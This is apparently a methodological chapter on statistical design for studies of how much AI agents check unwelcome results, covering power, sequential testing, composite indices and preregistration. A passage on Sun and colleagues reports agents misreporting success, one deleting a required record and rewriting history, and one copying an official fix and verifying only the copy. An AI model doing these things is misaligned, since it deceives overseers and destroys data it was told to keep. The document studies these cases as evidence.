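Bjarnason and colleagues report the largest set of repeated agent runs with a power analysis. They ran 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature on the same 500 software tasks ten times each, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of the ten overall scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the combination. Using the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, they calculate that each agent needs 9 passes through the tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 passes for a 1-point improvement.

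Nine passes over the 500 tasks come to 4,500 runs per agent. The calculation treats those tasks as fixed and has no equivalent of τ², so with enough passes a study could detect any difference, however small. That is appropriate for asking which agent is better on this benchmark, but not for deciding how many tasks a study needs.

The required number of runs also varies a lot between benchmarks. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which compares methods for automatically improving agents, calculates that detecting a 1.2-point gap takes 33 independent runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 181 on a command-line one. Detecting a 6.6-point gap takes 2 runs per method on the first and 6 on the second.

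Mustahsan and colleagues examined more directly how to divide effort between tasks and runs. They mostly used 64 trials per question on the 165 questions of GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and on 50 questions about retrieving facts from documents. They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance between single trials that comes from differences between questions. On GAIA it ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.77, for GPT-5 on the easiest. They conclude that the estimates settle by 8 to 16 trials per question on the two easier difficulty levels and by about 32 on the hardest.

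Those trial numbers partly depend on how the correlation was estimated. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two trials to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. The researchers explain that using only a few trials overstates the variance between questions. Their formula uses the variance of the question averages without subtracting the noise left in those averages, which alone would produce values of about 0.48, 0.35 and 0.30. Subtracting the noise, as in the earlier estimate of τ², removes most of the need for so many trials. Adding trials still makes the estimate more stable, but so does adding questions.

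Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, studied a behaviour closer to checking. Language models ran simulated laboratory campaigns in which each of 60 noisy measurements could test a new candidate or re-test an earlier one. The main experiment gave three models five prompts. They set the number of campaigns per prompt separately for each model, at 695 for Opus 4.7, 181 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 139 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or 5,075 campaigns in all. Separate sizes make sense because results vary more for some models than for others. The published confidence intervals imply that the paired differences in the quality of the final choice had a standard deviation of about 0.36 for Opus and 0.13 for Gemini. A study of checking may likewise need more pairs for one agent than for another.

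Even with these numbers, only one of six preregistered comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, telling DeepSeek how to select the winner improved its final choice by 0.070, slightly more than the 0.06 the study was designed to detect. When Karim and Keon repeated the comparison with 120 new seeds, the improvement was 0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.052.

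All 5,075 campaigns also searched the same computer-generated set of candidates. In a further experiment with real data on two proteins, GPT-6.1 Sol used 19% and 24% of its measurements for re-tests, compared with 44% on the generated set. The best simple strategy re-tested about a quarter of the time on the generated set but almost never on the protein data. Running thousands more campaigns on the generated set would not have revealed either difference.

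### From pass rates to counts

Except for the re-testing shares, all these measurements are of scores, mostly of whether an answer was right. The formulas also apply to counts because they depend only on variances, but the recommended numbers of runs do not carry over.

One reason is that the variance of a pass-or-fail result depends entirely on the pass rate and can't exceed 0.25. It is zero for a task that the agent always passes or always fails, and many tasks are close to that. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, about 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. By contrast, under the planning values, two runs of one version would have the same verification count less than one time in ten. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget between tasks and repeats. The method narrowed the confidence intervals on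 a programming benchmark by a median of 30.6%, but it may not transfer well to verification counts because its gains rely on repeated runs mostly agreeing.

A second reason is that the variance between tasks measures something different in a paired study. For an average score, it is mainly variation in difficulty, which is large. Pairing removes the equivalent variation, in the tasks' own levels of checking, and leaves only the variation in the effect. Suppose those levels have a variance of 36, as in the earlier comparison with an unpaired study. The intraclass correlation is then 36/(36 + 24) = 0.6 for single welcome runs, which is well within the range for GAIA, but 9/(9 + 59) ≈ 0.13 for the difference between one unwelcome run and one welcome run.

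Repeated runs can therefore narrow the confidence interval much more in a paired study of counts than in a benchmark. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited runs would narrow the interval for the typical model's score by at most 14%, compared with one run per problem. With the planning values for checks, the interval could narrow by up to 64%. Advice to use nearly all runs on new tasks is sound for benchmark scores but too strong here, unless τ² is much larger than assumed.

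### Planning from an uncertain pilot

The hardest quantity to estimate is τ². Suppose a pilot study has ten pairs with three runs of each version. If the planning values are right, its estimate of *S* will have a standard error of about 17, which is tolerable for a true value of 59. Its estimate of τ² will have a standard error of about 15, which is larger than the true value of 9. More than a quarter of such pilots will produce a negative estimate of τ², which an analyst might wrongly read as evidence that the effect is the same in every pair.

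Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, and their estimates of the variance between problems were never negative. But they had dozens of problems that differed widely in difficulty, so their results are weak evidence about what would happen with ten pairs.

It is safer to plan from the variance of the pilot's differences than to estimate the two variances separately. That variance already includes both, provided that the main study uses the same number of runs per version. The estimate is still rough, so the researcher can plan with an upper confidence limit instead. With ten pairs and roughly normal differences, multiplying the observed variance by 1.67 gives a limit that exceeds the true variance in four pilots out of five. If the pilot's variance equaled its expected value, this would raise the planned number of pairs from 57 to 95.

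If 95 pairs are too many to commit to at once, the researcher can build some of them, recalculate the variance of the differences, and then set the final number of pairs. This hardly affects the rate of false findings as long as the researcher chooses that number using only the variance of the differences and not their average.

The smallest difference that would matter to the researcher is a better input for planning than the pilot's average difference, which is too imprecise. In this example, the pilot's average has a standard error of 1.7 checks. If the pilot happened to show a difference of 4 when the true difference was 2, the formula would give 15 pairs, and the main study would have a power of about 30%.

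### When to simulate

The formula assumes that the average difference is roughly normal, that every pair has the same number of runs, and that the analyst will compare averages. When a study departs from these assumptions, for example because many runs contain no checks or because the analysis uses a ratio, simulation is more reliable. It takes a few steps:

1. Draw a level of checking and a true effect for each imaginary pair.
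2. Draw the counts for each run from a negative binomial distribution, adding excess zeros or a turn limit if the pilot had them.
3. Apply exactly the analysis planned for the real data, including any exclusions.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and record how often the result is significant.

With 2,000 simulated studies, the standard error of an estimated power of 80% is about 0.9 percentage points. The researcher should also run the simulation with an average effect of zero, since an analysis that finds an effect too often in that case has misleadingly high power. Running the simulation for several values of α and τ² shows which assumption the design depends on most.

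Simulation also reveals assumptions that are easy to miss in the formula. If effects are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, a task that averages 3 checks in the welcome version will have a negative expected count in the unwelcome version about 5% of the time. The researcher must then decide how effects vary in tasks with few checks, and the easiest solution is usually to draw a ratio for each pair instead of a difference.

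### Adding runs until the result is significant

A researcher whose first result narrowly misses significance may be tempted to add a few runs and test again. Suppose the agent treats both versions of the drug trial alike. The researcher runs each version five times and tests the difference at the 5% level. If the difference is not significant, the researcher adds five more runs of each version and tests all the data again.

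Each test is another opportunity for a significant result to appear by chance. The researcher keeps the first one and never checks whether it would have disappeared with more data. The overall rate of false findings for normally distributed data with a known variance is as follows.

| Number of tests | False findings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

A researcher who kept adding data and testing indefinitely would eventually find a significant difference, even if none existed. Testing after each additional batch of pairs produces the same rates of false findings if the batches are equal in size. Testing after adding runs to a fixed set of pairs raises the rate slightly less when the pair is the unit of analysis, because the choice of pairs contributes the same amount to the average at every test. Under the planning values, testing after each of ten runs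 per version would give false findings roughly 15% of the time.

Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. *CELEUS* (2026) explains that an interval designed for a fixed sample may no longer be valid if the analyst checks it as data come in and uses the data to decide when to stop.

### Planned sequential designs

Researchers can legitimately stop early if they plan for it. Group sequential designs, developed for clinical trials, fix the number of interim tests in advance and use a stricter threshold to keep the overall rate of false findings at 5%. Pocock's 1977 design, which *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) cites in its work on stopping rules, uses the same threshold for every test, which is p < 0.022 for three equally spaced tests.

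In the planning example with five runs of each version, the researcher would test after 16, 32 and 48 pairs. If the true difference is 2 checks, the study will stop after about 34 pairs on average, compared with 41 for the fixed design. If there is no difference, it will average about 47 pairs. The drawbacks are a larger maximum number of pairs and a stricter final test, under which a p-value of 0.03 after 48 pairs is not significant.

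O'Brien and Fleming's alternative makes the early tests very strict, with thresholds of about 0.0005, 0.014 and 0.045 for the three tests. The maximum is then only 42 pairs, but the study is less likely to stop early. This seems preferable when the researcher can run the full study anyway and mainly wants to avoid continuing after the answer is obvious.

Under either design, the researcher should add complete pairs in random order, with the same number of runs for each. If the pairs that are easiest to build come first and the study stops early, its conclusion will be about those easy pairs. Early stopping also exaggerates the effect. In the Pocock example, the study stops after 16 pairs only if the observed difference is at least 2.6 checks, which is more than the true value.

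Some newer methods don't require a fixed schedule of tests. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from an ordinary test with a planned sample size. At each step, their procedure calculates the probability that the completed test would be significant, assuming no effect in the data still to come. The researcher can stop whenever this probability passes a set threshold without raising the rate of false findings. This would suit a study where pairs become available irregularly.

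The method in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) instead stops sampling once estimates are precise enough. In an example with 200 test items and up to ten repetitions, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials across nine settings, with equivalent overall conclusions. Because the stopping rule depends on precision rather than a hypothesis test, it removes the incentive to stop at a significant result. The method needs care with counts, because a few that are low by chance also have a small variance and can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

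Any stopping rule that depends on the data will stop at different points if somebody repeats the study. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists this among the limitations of sequential testing because it can make results harder to reproduce. A researcher using such a rule should therefore publish the rule, the result of every interim test and the number of pairs at which the study stopped.

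## One index of scrutiny or several separate measures

The planning so far has assumed one measure, the verification count. But a transcript contains several signs of scrutiny. A researcher can count reruns, tests and reopened files separately, and the software records token totals anyway. (A published experiment on code cleanliness, examined later, compares ten measures.)

A researcher who uses more than one measure has to decide what counts as a positive result. One option is to combine the measures into a single score, a scrutiny index, which needs only one test. Another is to test each measure separately, with stricter thresholds to account for the number of tests. A third is to name one primary measure, test only that, and report the others descriptively.

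### How to build an index

Reruns and tokens have different units, so the analyst first divides each measure by its standard deviation across runs of a single welcome version, estimated in a pilot study. Suppose the 4 extra checks in the unwelcome version of the drug trial are the net result of 3 more reruns, 1 fewer test and 2 more reopened files. Suppose also that the logarithm of the token total is 0.15 higher, or about 16% more tokens. All the numbers are invented.

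| Measure | Within-pair difference | Reference standard deviation | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns | +3 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| Tests | −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Reopened files | +2 | 4 | +0.5 |
| Token total (log) | +0.15 | 0.3 | +0.5 |
| **Index (average)** | | | **+0.43** |

Kling, Liebman and Katz (2007), in the supplement to *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects*, built their indices this way. They studied a US lottery for housing vouchers and had 15 outcomes for adults, covering work, physical health and mental health. For each outcome $y_k$ they subtracted the control group's mean and divided by the control group's standard deviation. They reversed the sign where a higher value was worse, and then averaged:

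$$\text{index} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{y_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

In a paired study the means cancel when the analyst subtracts one version from the other, so only the standard deviations matter.

The researcher should set those standard deviations before the main study, because they determine the weights. If agents in the pilot had varied less in how often they reopened files, with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 4, the same drug trial would have an index of 0.8. Kling and colleagues used the control group as the reference so that the scale would not depend on the treatment, and the welcome runs of a pilot serve the same purpose here.

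A fixed reference also makes the index a weighted sum, so the paired t-test and sign-flip test apply unchanged. If the analyst estimates the standard deviations from the data under test, the t-test is no longer exact. Ristl, Urach and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for the analysis of multiple endpoints in small populations*, warn that this can produce too many false findings in small samples.

Standardised scores also depend on whether the standard deviation describes runs of one version or runs of many different tasks. Under the planning values, with a variance of 36 between tasks, an effect of 2 checks is 0.41 standard deviations on the first scale and 0.26 on the second. The standardised effect shrinks more for measures that depend heavily on the task, so the choice of scale also changes the weights. Rare actions get large weights because their standard deviations are small. If only one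 reference run in 25 contains a full rerun from the raw data, the standard deviation is about 0.2, and a single extra rerun adds 5 to the sum of standardised scores.

### Weights from the correlations

A plain average gives near-duplicates too much influence. Anderson (2008), in *Multiple Inference and Gender Differences in the Effects of Early Intervention*, re-evaluated three early-childhood programmes with an index that weights measures by the inverse of their covariance matrix. If Σ is that matrix for the standardised measures and **1** is a column of ones, the weights are

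$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Suppose two measures correlate at 0.9 with each other and each correlate at 0.3 with a third. The formula gives the two near-duplicates a weight of 26% each and the third measure 48%. When all the correlations are equal, the weights are equal too, and the result is the plain average.

The weights can also be negative. Suppose token totals correlate at 0.7 with both reruns and reopened files, which correlate at only 0.3 with each other. The formula then gives reruns and reopened files weights of 0.6 each and tokens a weight of −0.2, so an agent that used more tokens in the unwelcome version would get a lower scrutiny score. Ristl and colleagues mention negative weights as a drawback of this approach and add that its gain in power over the plain average is usually small. With ten pairs, the estimated correlations would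 also be too imprecise to set the weights reliably.

Principal components analysis, another common way to set weights, does roughly the opposite, giving more weight to measures that correlate strongly with the rest. Kling and colleagues rejected it because it would have given high blood pressure less weight than asthma only because high blood pressure correlated less with the other health outcomes. The plain average seems the best default for scrutiny as well, once the researcher has removed obvious duplicates by hand.

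O'Brien (1984), in *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints*, had already turned both kinds of weighting into tests of whether one group does better overall. He also proposed a test in which the analyst ranks all the subjects on each measure, adds up each subject's ranks, and compares the sums between groups. This rank test performed well in all his simulations, and he recommended it for general use.

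To adapt this method to pairs, the analyst ranks the within-pair differences on each measure by size, ignoring their signs, and then restores the signs. Each pair's score is the sum of its signed ranks, and a sign-flip test reverses the signs of all of a pair's measures together. A run with 77 checks would then count only as the largest difference, however extreme it was. The drawback is that the result has no natural size, and even a standardised average, such as 0.43 standard deviations of scrutiny, is hard for most readers to picture.

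### The case for an index

An unwelcome result may make an agent slightly more careful in every way. It might rerun the analysis a little more often, reopen a few more files and reason for longer, with each change too small to detect alone. Much of the noise is specific to one measure, so averaging the measures cancels part of it and keeps the shift they share. This helps most when the sample cannot be enlarged, which is why Ristl and colleagues recommend combined measures for trials in rare diseases. A study that needs two days of skilled work per pair is also hard to enlarge.

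Combining the measures into an index also leaves only one test. The FDA, the US drug regulator, notes that a single test of a composite outcome creates no multiplicity problem, though it wants researchers to examine the components carefully. An index avoids the multiplicity problem only if the researcher fixes its components in advance, since otherwise each subset of the measures is another possible index.

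An index worked well in Kling and colleagues' study. The offer of a voucher to move to a low-poverty area improved all five mental-health outcomes, by 0.05 to 0.13 standard deviations. The index of the five rose by 0.079 (standard error 0.030), a clearly significant increase.

### The case for separate measures

In the same experiment, combining outcomes into an index hid changes in some of them. Obesity fell by 5 percentage points, or 0.10 standard deviations, which was significant before correction for multiple tests. But the other four physical-health outcomes changed little and in different directions, so the physical-health index rose by only 0.012. The average over all 15 outcomes rose by 0.036 with a standard error of 0.020, which was not significant, even though mental health had improved.

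A significant difference in the combined index is evidence only that something about the agent's checking changed. Someone who wants to fix uneven checking needs to know whether the agent skips reruns or fails to reopen its files, and testing each measure separately can show this.

The difficulty is the number of tests. With four measures correlated at 0.3 and no real effects, tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false finding about 17% of the time. Corrections reduce this by making each test stricter:

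- The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/4 = 0.0125 for four measures. It limits the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false finding, to 5%, whatever the correlations.
- The Holm correction, which Sepidband and colleagues used for their token totals, limits the same rate. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni.
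- The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the significant results. The analyst compares the *k*th smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05*k*/*m*, finds the largest one that passes, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

These can lead to three different conclusions from the same data, as in this invented example.

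| Measure | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Token total | 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| Reopened files | 0.032 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| Tests | 0.300 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only reruns are significant with Bonferroni. Holm adds the token total, and Benjamini-Hochberg adds reopened files as well.

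Holm suits a study with a few measures when a positive result on any of them would support the claim that the agent checks more, because one false positive is then enough to lead to the claim being made in error. Plain Bonferroni's only advantage over Holm is that it is easier to explain and plan with. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for screening dozens of measures to find candidates for a later study. Its guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation, but it may not hold for measures that replace each other, because these may be negatively correlated.

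Kling and colleagues used a resampling method that accounts for the correlations between measures. A paired study can do something similar by reversing the signs of all four measures together and recording the largest standardised difference each time. At a correlation of 0.3, the resulting threshold is barely less strict than Bonferroni's, but the method helps more when the measures are near-duplicates.

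A middle course is to build one index for each group of related measures. Schochet (2008) recommends this in *Guidelines for Multiple Testing in Impact Evaluations of Educational Interventions*, written for the US Institute of Education Sciences. Researchers sort outcomes into domains in the study protocol, test one composite per domain, and correct only for the number of domains. In a study of checking, reruns, tests and reopened files could form one domain and tokens another. Correcting for two domains requires a sample 21% larger than a single test would need, compared with 42% larger if the four measures were tested separately.

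### The case for one primary measure

Ristl and colleagues explain that the international guideline on statistics for clinical trials generally recommends one primary endpoint, the one most relevant to the trial's purpose. A single primary measure needs no correction for multiple testing and keeps its units. Readers can understand and dispute a finding such as "two more checks per run", and a second team can try to reproduce it without copying another team's index weights.

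It also requires the researcher to state what the hypothesis is about. If the claim is that agents check unwelcome results more, the evidence is the checks they make. Agents spend most of their tokens on other work, since testing and verification took up only a small part of the runs that Bai and colleagues divided into phases.

The verification count is arguably already an index. It adds up reruns, tests and reopened files, counting each action as one rather than scaling each type of action by its standard deviation. These weights are crude, but readers can see them, and they don't depend on a pilot.

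The researcher risks choosing the wrong primary measure. An agent might react to an unwelcome result by reasoning at length about possible errors without making any extra tool calls, and a study whose primary measure is the verification count would miss this. The researcher can reduce the risk by listing the other measures in a fixed order after the primary one and testing each at the 5% level until one is not significant. This keeps the familywise error rate at 5%, but if the primary measure is not significant, none of the others can be tested.

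Requiring a significant effect on every measure, as drug trials sometimes do when a treatment has to help with several symptoms, would be much too strict. With four measures correlated at 0.3, each with 80% power, all four would be significant only about half the time.

### Four measures correlated at 0.3

The choice between these positions depends largely on how many measures change. Suppose a study has four measures, and the within-pair differences in any two of them correlate at 0.3 across pairs. Suppose also that some or all of the measures shift by 0.3 standard deviations of those differences. (The planning example's effect of 2 checks is 0.32 standard deviations with two runs of each version.) A single uncorrected test at the 5% level then needs 88 pairs for 80% power, by the usual normal approximation.

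The average of *m* standardised measures with a common correlation ρ has a variance of

$$\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m} = \frac{1 + 3 \times 0.3}{4} = 0.475.$$

If all four measures shift by 0.3, the index also shifts by 0.3 but has only 0.475 times the variance of a single measure, so it needs 0.475 times as many pairs as a test of one measure. If only one measure shifts, the index shifts by a quarter as much. The required number of pairs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the index then needs 0.475 × 16 = 7.6 times as many pairs as a test of that measure alone.

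A Bonferroni-corrected test of one shifted measure uses a significance threshold of 0.0125, so the difference must exceed 2.50 standard errors instead of 1.96. The test needs (2.50 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.42 times the sample of an uncorrected test, regardless of the results on the other measures.

| Measures that shift | Index, relative sample | Index, pairs | Corrected test of one shifted measure, pairs |
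|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.48 | 42 | 124 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 74 | 124 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 166 | 124 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 663 | 124 |

The top row is slightly unfair to separate tests, because a researcher with four shifted measures has four chances of a significant result. With about 60 pairs, there is an 80% chance that at least one corrected test is significant. That is still more pairs than the index needs, and on average the tests would detect fewer than two of the four real shifts.

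The bottom row gives the stronger reason not to rely on an index alone. An index that suits the situation needs 18 fewer pairs than corrected tests need to find at least one effect, but one that doesn't needs over 500 more. When two measures rise by 0.3 and the other two fall by the same amount, the expected index is zero, so no sample is large enough to detect these changes with the index.

Usually all four measures shift, but by different amounts. With these correlations, the index needs fewer pairs than a corrected test of the most responsive measure if the other three shift by at least 44% as much. The threshold rises to 59% against an uncorrected test, but researchers can use that test only if they named the most responsive measure in advance.

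Two refinements reduce the problems that mixed effects cause. Ristl and colleagues describe a rule for trials that accepts a combined result only if every component also points in the right direction. The drug trial's index would fail this rule because tests fell. *Procedures for Two-Sample Comparisons with Multiple Endpoints Controlling the Experimentwise Error Rate* explains how to follow a global test with tests of individual measures. To claim an effect on reruns, the analyst must find a significant combined result for every set of measures that includes reruns. With four measures there are eight such sets, and each test can use the full 5% level. However, one of the sets contains all four measures, so if only reruns shift, this method requires the same 663 pairs.

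### Whether the measures have a common cause

An index is easiest to interpret if one disposition, such as distrust of the result, drives all its components. Reruns, reopened files and tokens may rise together without a shared disposition, because every check uses tokens and a token total therefore partly counts the checks again. Even if reruns and reopened files were uncorrelated, a token total that got half its variance from each would have a correlation of about 0.7 with both.

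One kind of check may also substitute for another. An agent might always make 8 checks in the welcome version and 10 in the unwelcome one, choosing at random for each check whether to rerun the analysis or reopen a file. Within each version, every extra rerun means one fewer reopened file, so the two counts have a correlation of −1. An index that adds them would fail a test for internal consistency, which psychologists use to decide whether questionnaire items belong together. Yet that sum is the best possible measure of the agent's caution, because it has no noise. A low or negative correlation between kinds of check is therefore no reason to keep them as separate measures.

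Substitution between checking and thinking is harder to deal with, and there is some evidence of it. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation a model spends on a task. More reasoning came with more actions on the software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every level. Raising the effort from low to the highest setting tested nearly doubled the number of model calls, from 14.7 to 28.4, and raised the cost per task from $0.27 to $1.24.

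The trend changed when reasoning was switched off. On tasks that it solved at every level, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with no reasoning. Its reasoning tokens disappeared, but the cost of its input tokens rose twelvefold because it kept rereading a longer history. A single token total would therefore have combined a fall in reasoning tokens with a rise in input tokens, and an index that included reasoning tokens and calls would also have combined a fall with a rise.

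*Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) found a third pattern when it compared an ordinary prompt with one that expressed trust in the agent. Across nine debugging scenarios, the trusting prompt raised the number of investigation steps from 23 to 42, but the agent verified its work in only one scenario, compared with none under the ordinary prompt. An index dominated by steps would have shown a large increase in scrutiny. The evidence is weak because this first experiment ran each scenario once per prompt and relied on manual scoring, and its table lists more hidden issues than total issues. A follow-up with five runs also found a large increase in steps, but the number of reported surface issues rose, whereas it had fallen in the first experiment.

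### More checking is not always better checking

Combining several measures of how much an agent checks into an index does not show how well it checks, because the index is only a steadier measure of amount. Sun and colleagues provide good evidence that the amount and quality of checking do not always go together.

They had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in the transcripts and counted three kinds of verification: planning a check, running a verification command, and confirming that a result matched expectations. They also removed access to the official fixes from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. On this version, all eight models verified more at high effort than at low effort, both on tasks that a model passed at both levels and on tasks that it failed at both. On a command-line benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5's average count rose from 6.6 at low effort to 12.3 at high effort on tasks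 it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

Success rates followed no such uniform pattern. On the 44 software tasks, five models solved more at the highest effort than at the lowest level with reasoning, one solved the same number, and two solved fewer. Since each model attempted each task only once per level, some of these changes are surely noise. The results show that the amount of verification is a poor guide to its value. They don't show that verification is useless, since higher effort often raised overall success elsewhere.

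Individual runs explain some of the gap. On one task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the external test. Its low-effort run passed. On another task, GLM-5.2 verified more at maximum effort but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep. In a version of the benchmark that did contain the official fixes, GPT-5.6-sol found one, copied it over its own file, ran the tests and confirmed that the two files matched exactly. A counting rule would credit that run with several checks, though they verified only the copy.

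These counts are also imperfect, because one of the eight models under study labelled the steps, and an agent may plan a check without making it. But the direction of the result was consistent across models, and it agrees with Luo and colleagues, whose agents checked nearly all their solutions but still missed many of the wrong ones.

A researcher who wants to know whether the checks are useful can plant the same mistake in both versions and record whether the agent finds it. That outcome should be reported separately from the scrutiny index. If an agent made many extra checks of the unwelcome result and still missed the mistake, averaging the two measures would produce a middling score that obscures both the extra checking and the missed mistake.

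### Correlations that would justify an index

Two measures such as reruns and reopened files have three correlations, only two of which matter. Larger tasks lead to more of both, so the correlation across all runs in a study partly reflects differences in task size, which pairing removes. With the planning variances of 36 between tasks and 24 between runs, two measures that depend equally on task size would have a correlation of 0.6 across all welcome runs, even if they were unrelated among runs of the same task.

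The run-level correlation concerns repeated runs of one version: do runs with more reruns than average also have more reopened files? The pair-level correlation concerns the true effects: do pairs in which the unwelcome result prompts many extra reruns also show many extra reopened files? The differences that an analyst observes combine the two. If both measures have the same variances, the correlation of the observed differences is

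$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\tau^2\, r_{\text{pair}} + (S/K)\, r_{\text{run}}}{\tau^2 + S/K}.$$

With the planning values and five runs of each version, τ² is 9 and S/K is 11.8. An observed correlation of 0.30 could then come from a pair-level correlation of 0.7 with no run-level correlation, or from a run-level correlation of 0.53 with no pair-level correlation. The index would be equally precise in both cases, but its meaning would differ. In the first, the tasks that prompt more reruns also prompt more file reading, as one would expect if a single disposition produced both. In the second, some runs are longer than others, and the agent's reactions to unwelcome results are uncorrelated across measures.

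High correlations between the measures make an index less useful statistically. With four measures that all shift equally, an index needs 25% as many pairs as a test of one measure when the observed correlation is zero, 70% as many when it is 0.6, and 93% as many when it is 0.9. An index therefore helps most when the run-level correlation is low or negative, the pair-level correlation is clearly positive, and the average shifts are in the same direction. The shifts matter most. An index can still work well when the effect is the same in every pair, which leaves no pair-level correlation to estimate.

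A pilot with ten pairs and five runs of each version can estimate a run-level correlation with a standard error of about 0.11. But a correlation computed from the ten observed differences has a standard error of about 0.3, and the pair-level correlation is even harder to estimate. Sun and colleagues published averages for their measures but no correlations, so their results can't provide an estimate either.

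Until somebody has measured these correlations, it seems unwise to rely entirely on an index. The researcher can instead split the 5% significance level between two tests, for example 4% for the verification count and 1% for a four-measure index. To detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations on the verification count, the study would then need 94 pairs instead of 88. With 94 pairs, the index test would have about 95% power if all four measures shifted by 0.3 standard deviations, so the study could also detect a broad change in behaviour that did not show up in the verification count.

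## Fixing the measure in advance or reporting every measure

A researcher who splits the significance level between a count and an index has to choose the split before seeing the results. The same goes for every other choice in the analysis, and most researchers make more of these choices than they notice.

Suppose a researcher has collected the transcripts for a larger study built on the drug trial but hasn't decided how to analyse them. They could define a check in at least four ways: a call to a recognised test framework, reading an object back, any step that obtains outside evidence, or whatever counts under the drug trial's own rule. They could count checks over the whole transcript, after the first estimate, or only between the first estimate and the first draft of the conclusion. They could express the effect as a difference or a ratio. They could keep every run, drop runs with more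 than 20 checks, or trim the most extreme pairs. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 analyses, and a reviewer would probably accept any of them.

Trying all 72 and reporting the best one is wrong. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that running only one is also a problem, because different data might have led the researcher to choose differently. Suppose one run in the unwelcome version contains 77 checks. The researcher reads the transcript, decides that the agent was investigating the finding of harm, and keeps the run. Had the same run occurred in the welcome version, the researcher might have decided that the agent was stuck in a loop and dropped it. Either decision looks reasonable and involves no second analysis, but over many studies such decisions push the estimates upwards.

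In *questions about too good to be true*, Gelman (2014) makes this point about a published study whose researchers may not have searched their data at all. They still had to choose which cases to exclude and which comparisons to make, and the data could have influenced those choices. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) extends the idea to steps before the analysis. Those steps matter a lot here because someone has to turn each transcript into a count before any statistical analysis.

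### How quickly false findings accumulate

If a researcher tests ten independent measures at the 5% level and none has a real effect, the probability of at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Measures of checking are rarely independent, since a long run tends to have more of everything. For two-sided tests with roughly normal estimates, independence is the worst case, and correlation lowers the 40%:

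| Correlation between any two of the ten measures | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 35% |
| 0.6 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 5% |

The average number of false findings per study is 0.5 in every row, but correlation concentrates them in fewer studies. Among studies with any false findings, the average is 1.25 when the measures are independent and about four when their correlation is 0.9. A researcher could easily mistake four agreeing measures for corroboration.

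The 72 analyses all use the same transcripts, so their results should be strongly correlated. If the correlation between every pair were 0.9, at least one would be significant by chance in about 21% of studies. Multiple-testing corrections can adjust for a list of 72 tests, but not for a single test that the researcher chose by looking at the data.

The real correlations are unknown, but a researcher can easily measure their effect by splitting each pair's welcome runs at random into two groups, labelling one group "unwelcome", applying all 72 analyses, and repeating this many times. Because both groups are really welcome runs, every significant result is a false positive. This leaves out variation in the effect between pairs, but it would show how much the choice of analysis can raise the false-positive rate. If at least one of the 72 analyses were significant in only 6% or 7% of the splits,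 fixing the measure in advance would matter little, but if that figure were above 20%, it would be essential.

### The case for preregistration

Preregistration is a public, dated commitment to hypotheses, measures and analysis before the data are collected. Psychologists adopted it widely after many published findings failed to replicate. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn had shown in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data can greatly raise the rate of false findings.

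Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that agent experiments need preregistration even more than experiments on people do. Experiments on people leave researchers many choices, but each new attempt takes time and money. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. Agent experiments leave researchers many choices and are also cheap to rerun, and readers of the published paper can't see the abandoned attempts. Besides statistical choices, Vaccaro lists the model version, the wording of the prompt, the limit on turns, and whether to retry a failed run.

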